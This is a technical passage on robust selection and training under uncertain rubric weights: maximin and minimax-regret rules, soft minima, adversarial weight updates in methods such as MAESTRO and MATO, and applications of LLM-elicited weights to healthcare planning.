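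It can also help to break the results down by difficulty, because a change of weights could move effort from hard criteria to easy ones without changing the average. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) compares ordinary GRPO with a reward from item response theory, a family of statistical models for test questions. The final average scores were almost identical, at 59.4 and 59.2 for Qwen3.5-2B and 53.7 and 53.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper also divides criteria into four bands by how poorly the original model did on them.

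Some of the comparison should also use a judge that played no part in training. *MetaRubric* (2026), which shifts weight towards the criteria a policy still fails (see "Ensembles of rubrics"), measures those failures in a separate grading pass that doesn't affect the training reward. That pass can still repeat the judge's mistakes if it uses the same judge model. People can provide a more independent check by comparing pairs of outputs from the nominal and re-run searches without knowing which is which. They should record both which output they prefer and how the two differ, since readers who are evenly split on which is better may still agree that one is more accurate and the other clearer.

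## Choosing for the worst case over a set of plausible weights

When tests show that the weights matter and nobody can settle them, a designer can look for a candidate whose total stays acceptable under every plausible weighting. The *worst-case score* of candidate y is the lowest total it receives anywhere in the plausible set W:

R(y) = min over w in W of w·s(y)

The *maximin* choice is the candidate with the highest worst-case score. In the running example, A's lowest total is 60 and D's is 57, both at an accuracy weight of 0.4. B's lowest total is 50, at a weight of 0.8. C scores 62 at every weight, so it is the maximin choice, even though it does not rank first under any weighting. Choosing C instead of A lowers the score at the nominal weight of 0.6 by 8 points and raises the worst-case score by 2.

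### Checking only the corners

If the plausible set has flat sides, a candidate's total at any weights in it is a mixture of its totals at the corners, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Finding the worst-case score therefore takes one weighted sum per corner, and the running example has only two corners, at 0.4 and 0.8. An evolutionary search can rank its population by worst-case score without any extra work from the judge, since the score vectors are the same. (For learning algorithms in which an opponent sets the weights, see "Training a policy against an adversary that sets the weights".)

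Some choices are continuous. A designer might have to decide what share of a training set to take from each of several sources, and might assume that every criterion score changes linearly with those shares. Hu and Mehrotra (2012), in *Robust and Stochastically Weighted Multiobjective Optimization Models and Reformulations*, introduced a robust weighted-sum model for decisions with several criteria and several experts. It minimises the worst-case weighted sum of costs over a given set of weights. With scores instead of costs, and x for the decision, the model becomes:

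maximise z, subject to z ≤ w·s(x) for every corner w of the plausible set

The constraints keep z at or below the lowest corner total, and maximising z raises it to that value. If the scores and the limits on x are linear, this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

Listing the corners can be the hard part, as with the 252 corners for ten criteria in the test protocol. Wei (2020), in *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods*, notes that converting a list of inequalities into a list of corners becomes more difficult as the number of dimensions grows. Ogryczak, in *On Robust Solutions to Multi-Objective Linear Programs*, avoids the list when each weight wᵢ has its own range from lᵢ to uᵢ. He uses duality, which pairs a linear minimisation with a linear maximisation that has the same optimal value. In terms of scores, the worst-case score equals the largest possible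 value of

t + (l₁a₁ + … + lₙaₙ) − (u₁b₁ + … + uₙbₙ)

where t + aᵢ − bᵢ ≤ sᵢ for every criterion, no aᵢ or bᵢ is negative, and t can be any number. Ten criteria then need 21 extra variables and 10 constraints instead of 252 constraints. For a single candidate with known scores, there is an even simpler method. Give every criterion its minimum weight, then add the remaining weight to the lowest-scoring criterion until it reaches its maximum, then to the next lowest, and so on.

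Hu and Mehrotra also prove that the optimal worst-case cost is increasing and concave in the weight set. For scores, the best guarantee falls as the plausible set widens, but each equal widening lowers it by no more than the one before. Suppose the accuracy weight can differ from 0.6 by up to h. A guarantees 70 − 50h, and C guarantees 62 for any h. The best guarantee therefore falls from 70 to 62 as h rises from 0 to 0.16, then stays at 62.

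### Choosing at random

A designer who may choose at random can guarantee more than 62 in expectation. If a fair coin decides between A and B, the expected total at accuracy weight w is

½(40 + 50w) + ½(90 − 50w) = 65

whatever w is. Finding the best lottery is itself a linear program, in which x is the list of probabilities. Here, the fair coin is the best lottery. No lottery can guarantee more than 65, because at w = 0.5 no candidate scores more than that.

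This guarantee applies before the coin lands. Afterwards, the user has either A, with a worst-case score of 60, or B, with 50, and both are lower than C's 62. Randomising makes sense when the choice recurs many times, the average result is what matters, and the right weights do not depend on how the coin lands. A policy that writes thousands of product descriptions might reasonably alternate between two styles. Randomising makes much less sense for a single decision, or when each output has to be good enough. Half of the answers would have an accuracy score of 40, and a patient who received one of them would not benefit from another patient's more accurate answer. Random choice can also be unfair, for example if two students with equally good theses get different marks because of a coin toss.

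### Designing the plausible set

If a designer won't say anything about the importance of the criteria, the plausible set is the full simplex. The worst-case score is then the lowest criterion score, which Ogryczak also derives as the limiting case. A and B drop to 40, D drops to 55, and C wins with 62. A low score for formatting hurts a candidate as much as an equally low score for factual accuracy. Adding a trivial criterion can lower a candidate's worst-case score but never raise it, so a long rubric tends to make this problem worse.

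Often the designer can at least put the criteria in order of importance. Suppose that w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ, and let mₖ be the average of the first k scores in that order. The weighted sum can then be rewritten as

w·s = (w₁ − w₂)m₁ + 2(w₂ − w₃)m₂ + … + nwₙmₙ

The coefficients are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of the running averages m₁ to mₙ. Its lowest possible value is the lowest running average. For example, scores of 95, 80 and 50, with the most important criterion first, have running averages of 95, 87.5 and 75, so the worst-case score is 75. The same scores in reverse order have a worst-case score of 50. Over the full simplex, the worst-case score would be 50 for both orders.

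In the running example, if the only constraint is that accuracy weighs at least as much as clarity, the worst-case scores are 65 for A, 40 for B, 62 for C and 57.5 for D. This changes the maximin choice from C to A. But an ordering still lets the top-ranked criterion have all the weight, so a designer who wants every criterion to count should also set minimum weights.

A box gives each weight its own range. Ogryczak shows that some boxes have a simple interpretation. If each weight can fall to zero or rise to a fixed multiple of its nominal value, the worst-case score is an average over the lowest-scoring criteria. With ten equally weighted criteria whose weights can double, it is the average of the five lowest scores. If each weight can instead rise or fall by half, the worst-case score is midway between that average and the nominal total. (For ranges with a lower limit, the theorem as printed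 gives the low-score average too much weight. The figures here follow from the paper's own definitions.)

Setting a separate range for each weight can admit combinations that nobody believes in. Suppose one panel member gives accuracy, clarity and concision weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. An essay that scores 70, 90 and 30 gets 66 from the first member and 62 from the second, so it beats an essay that scores 60 on everything. But a box built from the two sets of weights also contains 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which neither member would accept because both think clarity and concision matter equally. Those weights give the first essay only 58, which makes the second essay the maximin choice.

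Bokrantz and Fredriksson (2017), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for Pareto efficiency in robust multiobjective optimization*, describe a similar problem in radiation therapy. Planning for each objective's own worst case guards against combinations of errors that can't occur, which lowers the plan's quality under combinations that can. To avoid this with rubric weights, the designer can use the panel's weight vectors as the corners of the set or add constraints that link the ranges. The section "Ensembles of rubrics" discusses the related practice of taking the minimum over several whole rubrics.

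An ellipsoid around the nominal weights can represent which weights tend to move together across repeated elicitations. In *Robust Convex Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) showed that many important robust problems with ellipsoidal sets can be solved efficiently, exactly or approximately. If the ellipsoid lies inside the simplex, the worst-case score is the nominal total minus a multiple of the total's standard deviation across elicitations. With a standard deviation of 0.1 for the accuracy weight and a multiple of 2, A's worst-case score is 70 − 2 × 0.1 × 50 = 60, the same as for the interval from 0.4 to 0.8.

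### A soft minimum around the nominal weights

All these sets treat a weight vector as either plausible or not. An alternative is to allow any weights but add a penalty that grows as they depart from the nominal ones. *Relative entropy* is a standard measure of that departure. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two weight vectors are the same. If w⁰ is the nominal vector and τ is a positive number that sets the size of the penalty, the penalised worst case is

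S(y) = min over w of [w·s + τ(w₁ ln(w₁/w⁰₁) + … + wₙ ln(wₙ/w⁰ₙ))]

The minimum has an exact formula, which takes four steps to derive:

1. Let Z = w⁰₁e^(−s₁/τ) + … + w⁰ₙe^(−sₙ/τ), and define a new weight vector w* by w*ᵢ = w⁰ᵢe^(−sᵢ/τ)/Z. Its entries add up to 1.
2. Taking logarithms gives sᵢ = −τ ln Z − τ ln(w*ᵢ/w⁰ᵢ).
3. Substituting this for each score turns the expression in square brackets into −τ ln Z plus τ times the relative entropy of w from w*.
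4. That relative entropy is zero when w = w* and positive otherwise, so the minimum is −τ ln Z.

The result is a *soft minimum*:

S(y) = −τ ln(w⁰₁e^(−s₁/τ) + … + w⁰ₙe^(−sₙ/τ))

As τ grows very large, the soft minimum approaches the nominal total, and as τ approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score among the criteria with positive nominal weight. For large τ, it is roughly the nominal total minus V/(2τ), where V is the variance of the candidate's criterion scores under the nominal weights, so uneven scores lower the result. The table shows the effect on the three leading candidates, along with the accuracy weight w*₁ that produces A's result.

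| τ | A | B | C | Accuracy weight for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.9 | 57.1 | 62 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 63.8 | 54.6 | 62 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 56.0 | 49.2 | 62 | 0.11 |

C overtakes A when τ drops below about 38. By then, the accuracy weight used for A is well below 0.4, outside the range the designer allowed. The weights for all four candidates stay between 0.4 and 0.8 only if τ is at least about 62. Because τ has the same units as the scores, a designer who rescales the scores must rescale τ too.

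The main practical advantage of the soft minimum is that the weights shift gradually as the scores change, which suits gradient-based training. With an ordinary minimum over criteria, a tiny change in the scores can shift all the weight from one criterion to another.

### Minimax regret

The worst-case score doesn't take account of what the other candidates would have achieved under the same weights. *Minimax regret* does. It picks the candidate with the smallest maximum regret:

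max over w in W of [V(w) − w·s(y)]

Here V(w) is the best total available under weights w. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* (2025) traces maximin to Abraham Wald's work of 1945 and regret to Leonard Savage's of 1951. Regret is largest at a corner of the plausible set, so in the running example we only need to calculate regret at 0.4 and 0.8, where the best totals are 70 and 80.

| Candidate | Worst-case score | Regret at 0.4 | Regret at 0.8 | Largest regret |
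|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 62 | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| D | 57 | 13 | 21 | 21 |

Minimax regret picks A, while maximin picks C. C scores 2 points higher than A at a weight of 0.4 but 18 points lower at 0.8. The 18-point gap doesn't affect the maximin choice because maximin compares only each candidate's lowest score, and neither candidate scores lower at 0.8 than at 0.4.

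Maximin is the better rule when a low total is harmful in itself, for example if an answer scoring below 60 would be unsafe to publish. Regret is better when the designer expects to defend the choice to people with different priorities, each of whom will compare it with their own favourite. Randomising can also help with regret, but with different odds. The fair coin between A and B has an expected regret of 15 at 0.8, which is worse than always choosing A. Choosing A with probability 0.75 and B otherwise reduces the largest expected regret to 7.5.

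### Objections and replies

Worst-case methods are often criticised as too cautious. Here, C loses to A on 90% of the plausible set, and maximin picks C only because of accuracy weights between 0.4 and 0.44, where clarity counts at least 1.27 times as much as accuracy. The caution is justified if the designer can't rule out those weights, but if they are hard to believe, the set is too wide and should be narrowed. The designer can also limit how much the choice can lose at the nominal weights. A limit of 5 points would exclude C, and A would win.

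Another weakness is that the answer can depend on exactly where the set ends. Moving its lower end from 0.43 to 0.45 changes the maximin choice from C to A. Ogryczak gives an example with two costs that both have a nominal weight of 0.5. The robust solution has costs of 2 and 6 if neither weight can exceed 0.55, but 4.5 and 4.5 if the limit is 0.75. The switch comes at 0.625, which depends only on the available choices. Minimax regret is also sensitive to the set's endpoints, but less so in the running example. With the upper end at 0.8, it picks A for any lower end between 0.32 and the nominal weight. A designer should therefore repeat the calculation for several widths and report where the choice changes.

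Maximin also depends on where each scale starts. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* that subtracting a constant from a criterion's scores can change the worst-case choice, even though it can't change the ranking under any fixed weights. If the judge adds 20 points to every clarity score, A's worst-case score rises to 72 and C's only to 66, so maximin now picks A. The regrets stay the same, because the extra points raise every candidate's total equally at any given weight. This is a strong reason to prefer regret for rubrics, since few rubrics have a meaningful zero.

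The choice can also depend on the units of the scores, particularly when the plausible set is the full simplex. Scoring clarity out of 10 instead of 100 makes clarity the lowest score for all four candidates, and maximin then picks B. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* proposes replacing differences with ratios, so that a candidate's value is the lowest ratio of its total to the best total under the same weights. When the weights are completely unknown, this is the lowest ratio of any of the candidate's criterion scores to the best available score on that criterion. Changing the units doesn't affect these ratios, so C's value is 62/90, or 0.69, whether the judge scores clarity out of 10 or 100. Adding a constant to the scores does change the ratios, so the result still depends on where each scale's zero is set.

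Maximin can rate two candidates as equal even when one is plainly worse. If A scored 92 and 42 instead of 90 and 40, its worst-case score would be 62, the same as C's. A would beat C at every plausible weight except 0.4, where they would tie, and would lead by 10 points at the nominal weights. Maximin would still rank them equally, and a program might return C because it came first in the file. *Pareto robust optimization on Euclidean vector spaces* (2023) studies worst-case optima that avoid this problem, meaning that no other solution does at least as well in every plausible case and better in at least one. For a list of candidates, breaking ties by the nominal total is enough to find such a solution, as long as every nominal weight is positive and the nominal vector lies in the interior of the plausible set.

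One weakness of minimax regret, which maximin avoids, is that adding a candidate can change the choice between two others. Suppose a search finds candidate E, which scores 50 for accuracy and 100 for clarity. At an accuracy weight of 0.4, E's weighted score is 80, so A's largest regret rises from 10 to 20. E's largest regret is also 20, while C's stays at 18. Minimax regret now picks C instead of A, although neither candidate's scores have changed. Maximin picks C with or without E.

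This dependence is partly reasonable, because if E is reachable, A gives up more at 0.4 than the designer had thought. But the regrets keep changing as a search finds new candidates. A practical solution is to run a separate search at each corner first, record the best totals, and use them as fixed reference values in the main search. Ogryczak gives a linear form of minimax regret with such reference values, one for each weight vector on a list. If a corner search misses the best reachable candidate, its reference value will be too low, but it will be the same for every candidate.

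### Expected scores and averages over the worst weightings

A less cautious approach, maximising the expected total under a probability distribution over the plausible set, offers no protection against uncertain weights. The weighted sum is linear in the weights, so the expected total equals the total at the average weights. If every accuracy weight from 0.4 to 0.8 is equally likely, the average is 0.6, and the expected totals equal the nominal ones. A panel split evenly between 0.4 and 0.8 has the same average, so it would get the same answer.

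Averaging over only the worst fraction of the weightings is a compromise between the expected total and the worst case. Finance specialists call this measure *conditional value-at-risk*. The calculation ranks the weightings from worst to best for each candidate separately, then averages the candidate's total over, for example, the worst quarter. If all the weightings are equally likely, A's worst quarter covers weights from 0.4 to 0.5, where its total averages 62.5, so A narrowly beats C. They tie when the average covers the worst fifth, and C wins for any smaller fraction.

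Averages of this kind are less sensitive to the exact edge of the set, but they depend on a distribution that the designer may be unable to justify and a fraction that is also a matter of judgement. For the evenly split panel, the worst half of A's scores all come from the weight 0.4, so averaging over any fraction up to a half gives the worst-case score, and C wins. Ogryczak's boxes can produce a different kind of average, taken over a candidate's lowest criterion scores rather than over the worst weightings.

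If the scores are also uncertain, the method needs another step. *Robust Multicriteria Risk-Averse Stochastic Programming Models* (2015) combines conditional value-at-risk with a set of weight vectors and optimises the worst case over that set. A designer whose judge gives varying scores could likewise average the worst tenth of the totals under each weight vector and then take the lowest of those averages.

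### Weights from language models in healthcare planning

Boresta and colleagues applied Hu and Mehrotra's approach to weights obtained from language models. Their first problem was to schedule seven patients for one clinician in a 300-minute session. The criteria to minimise were the patients' waiting time, the clinician's idle time and overtime. They prompted Qwen3.5-4B to rate the importance of each criterion from 1 to 9 in three roles, representing patients, clinicians and schedulers. The model did this for ten invented descriptions of a clinic, with versions that showed longer waits or more overtime, and also with no description.

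The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds, seeing either each other's scores alone or both scores and arguments. For comparison, Boresta and colleagues also used a simple formula to move the original ratings towards their average. This produced 16 samples of weights, one for each combination of four conditions and four sources (the original ratings and the three revised versions). For each sample, they took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of each criterion's weight and allowed every weight vector within those ranges. They acknowledge that the resulting set can contain combinations of weights that no agent reported.

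The robust schedule differed from the schedule for the average weights in 10 of the 16 cases. In those ten, it raised the cost at the average weights by 0.01% to 8.1% (less than 1% in seven of them) and lowered the worst-case cost by 1.0% to 9.9%. One of the larger changes was in a case where the agents had argued about a clinic with high overtime. The schedule for the average weights had 50 minutes of waiting, 15 of idle time and 6 of overtime. The robust schedule had 23 minutes of waiting, 25 of idle time and 16 of overtime, even though overtime had the largest average weight. The weight on waiting could rise from its average of 0.41 to as much as 0.55, which would give the first schedule a high cost.

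The results also show that a procedure for reaching agreement can make the plausible set too small. The averaging formula reduced the differences between the agents' weights to about 27% of their original size. In the unmodified clinic condition, the robust and average-weight methods chose different schedules with the original ratings but the same schedule after averaging. The formula had added no evidence about the right weights, so the smaller set made them look more certain than they were. A designer should build the set from the ratings that people or models gave before any averaging. Pooling the ratings from all ten clinic descriptions makes the set too large, because a manager who knows which situation applies doesn't need protection against the other nine.

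In the second problem, larger Qwen models chose between pairs of plans for an emergency department's minor injuries unit. Each of the 11 plans had an average waiting time and weekly opening hours. Boresta and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the choices to estimate the weight on waiting, with a separate term for which plan came first. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from the fitted model, re-estimated the weight from each, and used the middle 95% of the estimates as the plausible interval. The table compares the robust plan with the plan for the average estimated weight.

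| Model and role | Interval for the weight on waiting | Change in waiting (minutes) | Change in weekly hours | Added cost at the average weight | Reduction in worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, patient | 0 to 1 | +1.5 | −10 | 10.3% | 28.6% |
| 9B, physician | 0 to 1 | +1.5 | −10 | 7.7% | 28.6% |
| 9B, operations | 0.55 to 1 | +2.1 | −26 | 31.2% | 22.6% |
| 27B, patient | 0.71 to 1 | +1.1 | −18 | 3.6% | 8.6% |
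| 27B, physician | 0.67 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 27B, operations | 0.58 to 0.80 | +1.0 | −8 | 0.2% | 4.0% |

Protecting against the worst case gives up the least for the 27B operations role, where the decision is close. The two plans tie at a weight of 0.658, just below the average estimate of 0.662. The estimate from the original choices was 0.645, which already selects the robust plan. For the 9B patient and physician roles, the robust plan is like candidate C in that no single weight makes it the best.

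The evidence for these intervals is weak. The agents mostly picked whichever plan they saw first. Knowing the plans' waiting times and opening hours clearly improved predictions of new choices in only two of the six cases, the 27B patient and operations roles. The two intervals from 0 to 1 allow every weight, so the robust plan for those roles depends only on the plans' outcomes and how the researchers scaled them.

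## Training a policy against an adversary that sets the weights

The worst-case rules in the previous section choose among candidates that already exist. During training, the policy keeps changing, and the weights under which it does worst change with it. A program can deal with this by alternating two updates. One adjusts the policy to raise its *weighted return*, the average weighted sum of its answers. The other adjusts the weights to lower that return, and so acts as an opponent, or *adversary*. Together they look for

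max over π of min over w in W of w·s(π)

where π is the policy, s(π) is its average score vector and W is the plausible set. This is the maximin rule with policies in place of candidates.

A policy can act as a lottery because it can give different answers on different occasions. In the running example, its best choice is to pick A or B with equal probability, as in the previous section, which guarantees an average score of 65. The adversary's best choice is to set the accuracy weight to 0.5. Neither side can then gain by changing its choice.

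### One round of the weight update

A common rule for the adversary is *multiplicative weights*. It gives each corner of the plausible set a probability and, after every round, multiplies that probability by e^(−ηT), where T is the policy's total at the corner and η sets the step size. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, so corners where the policy did badly gain probability. With η = 0.02, the first round of the running example goes as follows:

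1. The adversary gives the corners at 0.4 and 0.8 a probability of 0.5 each, so the average accuracy weight is 0.6.
2. The policy learns to write the best answer at that weight, which is A.
3. A's totals are 60 at the first corner and 80 at the second, so the multipliers are e^(−1.2) = 0.301 and e^(−1.6) = 0.202.
4. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.599 and 0.401, and the average accuracy weight is 0.560.

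A is still the best answer at 0.560, so the weight falls again, to 0.524 and then 0.493. B is the best answer at 0.493, so the next update moves the weight back to 0.524. From then on the policy alternates between A and B, and its average over many rounds approaches choosing each with equal probability. The latest policy is always either A or B, with a worst-case score of 60 or 50. To get the worst-case score of 65, the designer has to keep the policies from all the rounds and pick one at random for each request.

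The small steps matter because training only against the opponent's current strategy can cycle indefinitely, as Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* warns. With multiplicative weights, if each round finds the best policy for the current weights, a standard bound for scores from 0 to 100 guarantees that the mixture of 1,000 policies is within 1.9 points of the best possible worst-case score when there are two corners, and within 5.3 points when there are 252. Few developers could afford 1,000 full training runs. The bound no longer applies if they make one small policy update per round and keep only the final model.

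### Stated weights and unknown weights

In the game above, the policy must use the same mixture of answers whatever the right weights are. In many systems, the user instead states the weights with each request, and the policy adapts to them. The table compares the two approaches in the running example. The policy in the first row writes B if the user states an accuracy weight below 0.5, and A otherwise. Each column assumes that the stated weight is right.

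| Policy | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stated weight | 70 | 65 | 70 | 80 |
| Fair coin between A and B | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Always C | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |

When users know their priorities, following the stated weight scores at least as well as the coin or C at every weight, so it serves people with different priorities well. But if a user states 0.6 when 0.4 is right, that policy writes A and scores 60, less than the coin or C. Only the coin and C hedge against uncertainty about which weights are right.

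A worst-case figure can hide this difference, because the lowest entry in each of the first two rows is 65. A designer who reads that a policy is "robust to preferences" should therefore check whether the policy received the weights during the test. A policy that accepts stated weights is still useful to an uncertain designer, who can request answers at several weightings and compare them. ("Keeping the Pareto front instead of fixing weights" covers small sets of policies that serve the same purpose.)

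### From apprenticeship learning to language models

Syed and Schapire (2008), in *A game-theoretic approach to apprenticeship learning*, studied an apprentice that observes an expert but isn't given the reward, which they assume to be a weighted sum of known features. Their adversary uses multiplicative weights to find weights under which the apprentice does badly relative to the expert. They show that the apprentice can substantially outperform the expert. In the running example, suppose the expert always writes D. A policy that writes A with probability 0.55 and B otherwise averages 62.5 + 5w, which beats D by 7.5 points at every accuracy weight, so the improvement is guaranteed without knowing the expert's weights.

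Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, asked what written weights reveal about the intended ones. They treat a written reward as evidence, on the assumption that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. If s̃ is the average score vector that the written weights produce there, the probability that a designer with true weights w would write them is proportional to

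e^(β w·s̃)

where β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Dividing by the sum of the same expression over all the weights the designer could have written gives a probability, and Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over w.

This suggests that a weight written in a rubric is often weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a designer tested an accuracy weight of 0.6 on the four candidates in the running example and kept it because A won. A would have won with any weight above 0.5. If β is 0.1 and the designer could have written any weight from 0 to 1, a true weight of 0.6 is 2.7 times as likely as 0.4, but 0.8 is 3.5 times as likely as 0.4, so the evidence doesn't favour 0.6 just because the designer wrote it. If all the designer's test drafts scored the same on a criterion, they give no evidence about its weight, which should therefore have a wide range in the plausible set.

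Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot whose designer had planned for dirt, grass and a target but not for lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on the training map, so the method left that weight uncertain. The robot chose the path with the best return under the worst of several sampled weight vectors. It avoided the lava, although less reliably when it first had to classify the terrain from noisy readings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same caution would make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the approach to designers who write a different reward for each environment, and combines those rewards as separate observations. Someone who writes a different rubric for each prompt could pool the rubrics in a similar way.

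In 2024, Park and colleagues published a max-min formulation of multi-objective reinforcement learning. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a game in which the adversary can choose any point on the weight simplex and emphasises the worst-performing objective. With no limits on the weights, a trivial criterion can count as much as an essential one, as in the previous section.

### MAESTRO

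*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) presents MAESTRO, a method that trains a single language model to follow stated weights. The weights go at the start of the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each criterion. For example, when asked which animals a person can hunt for fun, the trained model lists some if helpfulness has all the weight, adds advice about laws and licences if the weights are equal, and refuses if harmlessness has all the weight.

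Training requires a rule for choosing which weights to put in the prompts, and Lee and colleagues prove that drawing them from a fixed distribution can favour a policy that does worse on the hard weightings, where returns are lowest. Suppose that 10% of the weightings are hard. One policy returns 75 on the easy weightings and 45 on the hard ones, while another returns 70 and 50. The first has the higher average, 72 against 68, despite its lower return on the hard weightings. In general, if one policy gains Δ over another on the easy weightings and loses Δ on a hard share ε, its average is higher by (1 − 2ε)Δ. Training on the average therefore favours it whenever hard weightings make up less than half of the distribution.

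MAESTRO's adversary is a Dirichlet distribution over weight vectors, with a parameter αᵢ for each criterion. All the parameters start at 1, which makes every weighting equally likely. Each iteration has three steps:

1. The program draws eight weight vectors, has the policy write an answer for each, and calculates a return R for each answer.
2. For each criterion, it averages (R − R̄)(ln wᵢ − mᵢ) over the eight answers, where R̄ is their mean return and mᵢ is the expected value of ln wᵢ under the current distribution. The result, gᵢ, is negative if answers with a high weight on criterion i tend to have low returns. The program then multiplies αᵢ by e^(−ηgᵢ), which makes such weights more likely.
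3. It draws weights for 64 prompts from the new distribution and trains the policy on its answers with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

With two criteria, g = (0.5, −0.5) and η = 0.1, the parameters move from (1, 1) to (0.95, 1.05), so the average weight on the first criterion falls from 0.5 to 0.475. The update is a form of *mirror descent*, which takes gradient steps on a transformed scale. Here the scale is logarithmic, so the parameters stay positive.

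Lee and colleagues use a Dirichlet distribution over weights because a single worst weight vector could change abruptly and would give the policy credit for improving at only one point. They cap each of the distribution's parameters at 100 to keep it from shrinking to a point. With two criteria, a Dirichlet distribution can peak once in the interior or at the two ends, but it cannot single out two separate hard regions in the middle.

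### Fronts and training cost

The experiments used Llama 2 7B on two sets of conversations, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and on summaries of Reddit posts. A separate reward model scored each criterion. The table gives results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. "Lowest return" is the minimum return across 11 weightings, and *hypervolume* is the area of the score plane between the front and a fixed poor reference point. Higher is better for both.

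| Method | How it covers the weightings | Lowest return | Hypervolume | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | A separate policy for each of 11 weightings | not reported | not reported | 101.9 |
| Rewarded Soups | Averages the parameters of single-criterion models | 0.29 | 8.8 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | Does the same with models trained on mixed criteria | 0.41 | 9.5 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context | Puts target scores in the prompt | 0.02 | 6.6 | 20.1 |
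| Panacea | Builds the weights into added layers, with a fixed training distribution | 0.32 | 7.7 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | Puts the weights in the prompt, with an adversary | 0.76 | 10.6 | 9.0 |

MAESTRO also did best on both measures for humour and helpfulness on BeaverTails. Scores are averaged over five random seeds, and the leads are much larger than the variation between them. On summaries, its hypervolume was almost the same as that of Bone Soups (1.48 and 1.47), and its lowest return was worse than those of three baselines. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the criteria, which rank summaries almost independently and so leave little trade-off for any method to learn.

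Most of the saving in computation comes from training only one model. A single MORLHF run took about 9.3 GPU hours on average, slightly more than the whole of MAESTRO. The adversary adds little computation, but the table doesn't show how much it contributes to quality, because the baselines also differ from MAESTRO in other ways. A separate test on HH-RLHF isolates its effect better by replacing it with each of three fixed Dirichlet distributions. The distribution concentrated on balanced weights was the best of the three on the harmlessness and helpfulness pair, but the worst on the humour and helpfulness pair. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs, with a modest advantage on the first and a larger one on the second. This is good evidence for adapting the training weights when nobody knows in advance which ones will be hard.

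Lee and colleagues also report the gap between the best-served and worst-served weightings, which was smallest for MAESTRO on BeaverTails. They caution that a policy can have a small gap because it does not use the stated weights. The fair coin in the running example has a gap of zero for this reason.

These results don't measure protection against wrongly stated weights, because every test scores an answer with the same weights that appeared in its prompt. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier method, RMOD, that addresses unknown weights. It leaves the model unchanged and recalculates the worst-case weights at every step of writing an answer, so nobody has to state any.

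### Moving the weights during generation

MATO also adjusts the weights while the model writes, but it starts from weights that the user supplies. For each preference, it compares the probability of every word (strictly, every token) with and without an instruction describing that preference. The logarithm of the ratio serves as a score, and MATO adds up these scores over the text so far. If Rₖ is the running score for preference k, its new weight is proportional to

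(initial weight) × e^(−Rₖ/τ)

This is the previous section's formula for the soft minimum's weights, applied to an unfinished answer. A preference gains weight if the answer has so far satisfied it less well than the others, and a large τ keeps the weights close to the user's.

Suppose the user gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and clarity 0.2, and τ is 1, the value Luo and colleagues used. If accuracy's running score is ahead by 1, its weight drops to 0.60. If it is ahead by 3, its weight drops to 0.17. The weights can therefore move quite far from the user's, and they can move further in a long answer because the running scores are sums. Luo and colleagues tried a moving average that discounts older words, and on 100 queries it raised both the average score and the score of the worst-served preference.

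The main tests of MATO used 945 queries with four preferences each, and GPT-4o scored every preference from 1 to 5. With MATO, the worst-served preference scored 0.03 to 0.14 points higher than with the next-best method, depending on the model. In a smaller test with Qwen3-0.6B, fixing the weights at their initial values lowered that score from 1.87 to 1.80. The differences are small, and all the experiments used a single fixed seed. MATO avoids training but generates text more slowly. Each token takes from 0.16 seconds with two preferences to 0.56 with ten, or 0.12 to 0.15 if the computations run in parallel.

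MATO is meant to keep an answer from neglecting something the user asked for. If the user's initial weights are wrong, the adjustment might move them closer to the right ones, but only by chance. Like the maximin choice, the result also depends on where each scale starts, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that offsets between the scores can affect the comparison.

### When a low return is unavoidable

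An adversary that picks the weights that give the lowest return can waste training on weights under which no policy does well. Suppose the questions are so hard that no answer scores more than 20 for accuracy. The policy can write answer P, which scores 20 for accuracy and 50 for clarity, or answer Q, which scores 10 and 90. The plausible accuracy weights run from 0.2 to 0.9, and the policy currently writes P whatever weights the user states.

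| Stated accuracy weight | Policy's total | Best available total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44 | 74 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 23 | 23 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises return sets the weight to 0.9, where P is already the best answer and the policy can't improve. An adversary that maximises regret, the gap between the best available total and the policy's own, sets it to 0.2, where the policy would gain 30 points by switching to Q. The lemma about hard regions doesn't cover the first case, because it assumes a better policy exists for the hard weightings.

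MAESTRO's adversary avoids part of the problem by normalising the scores. It replaces each score with a number between 0 and 1 that shows how the answer compares with the other seven in the batch on that criterion. These numbers always average 0.5 for each criterion, so low accuracy scores across the whole batch no longer lead the adversary to put more weight on accuracy. In the example, a policy that always writes P has an expected return of 0.5 at every weight, so the adversary gains nothing by keeping the weight at 0.9 or by moving it to 0.2.

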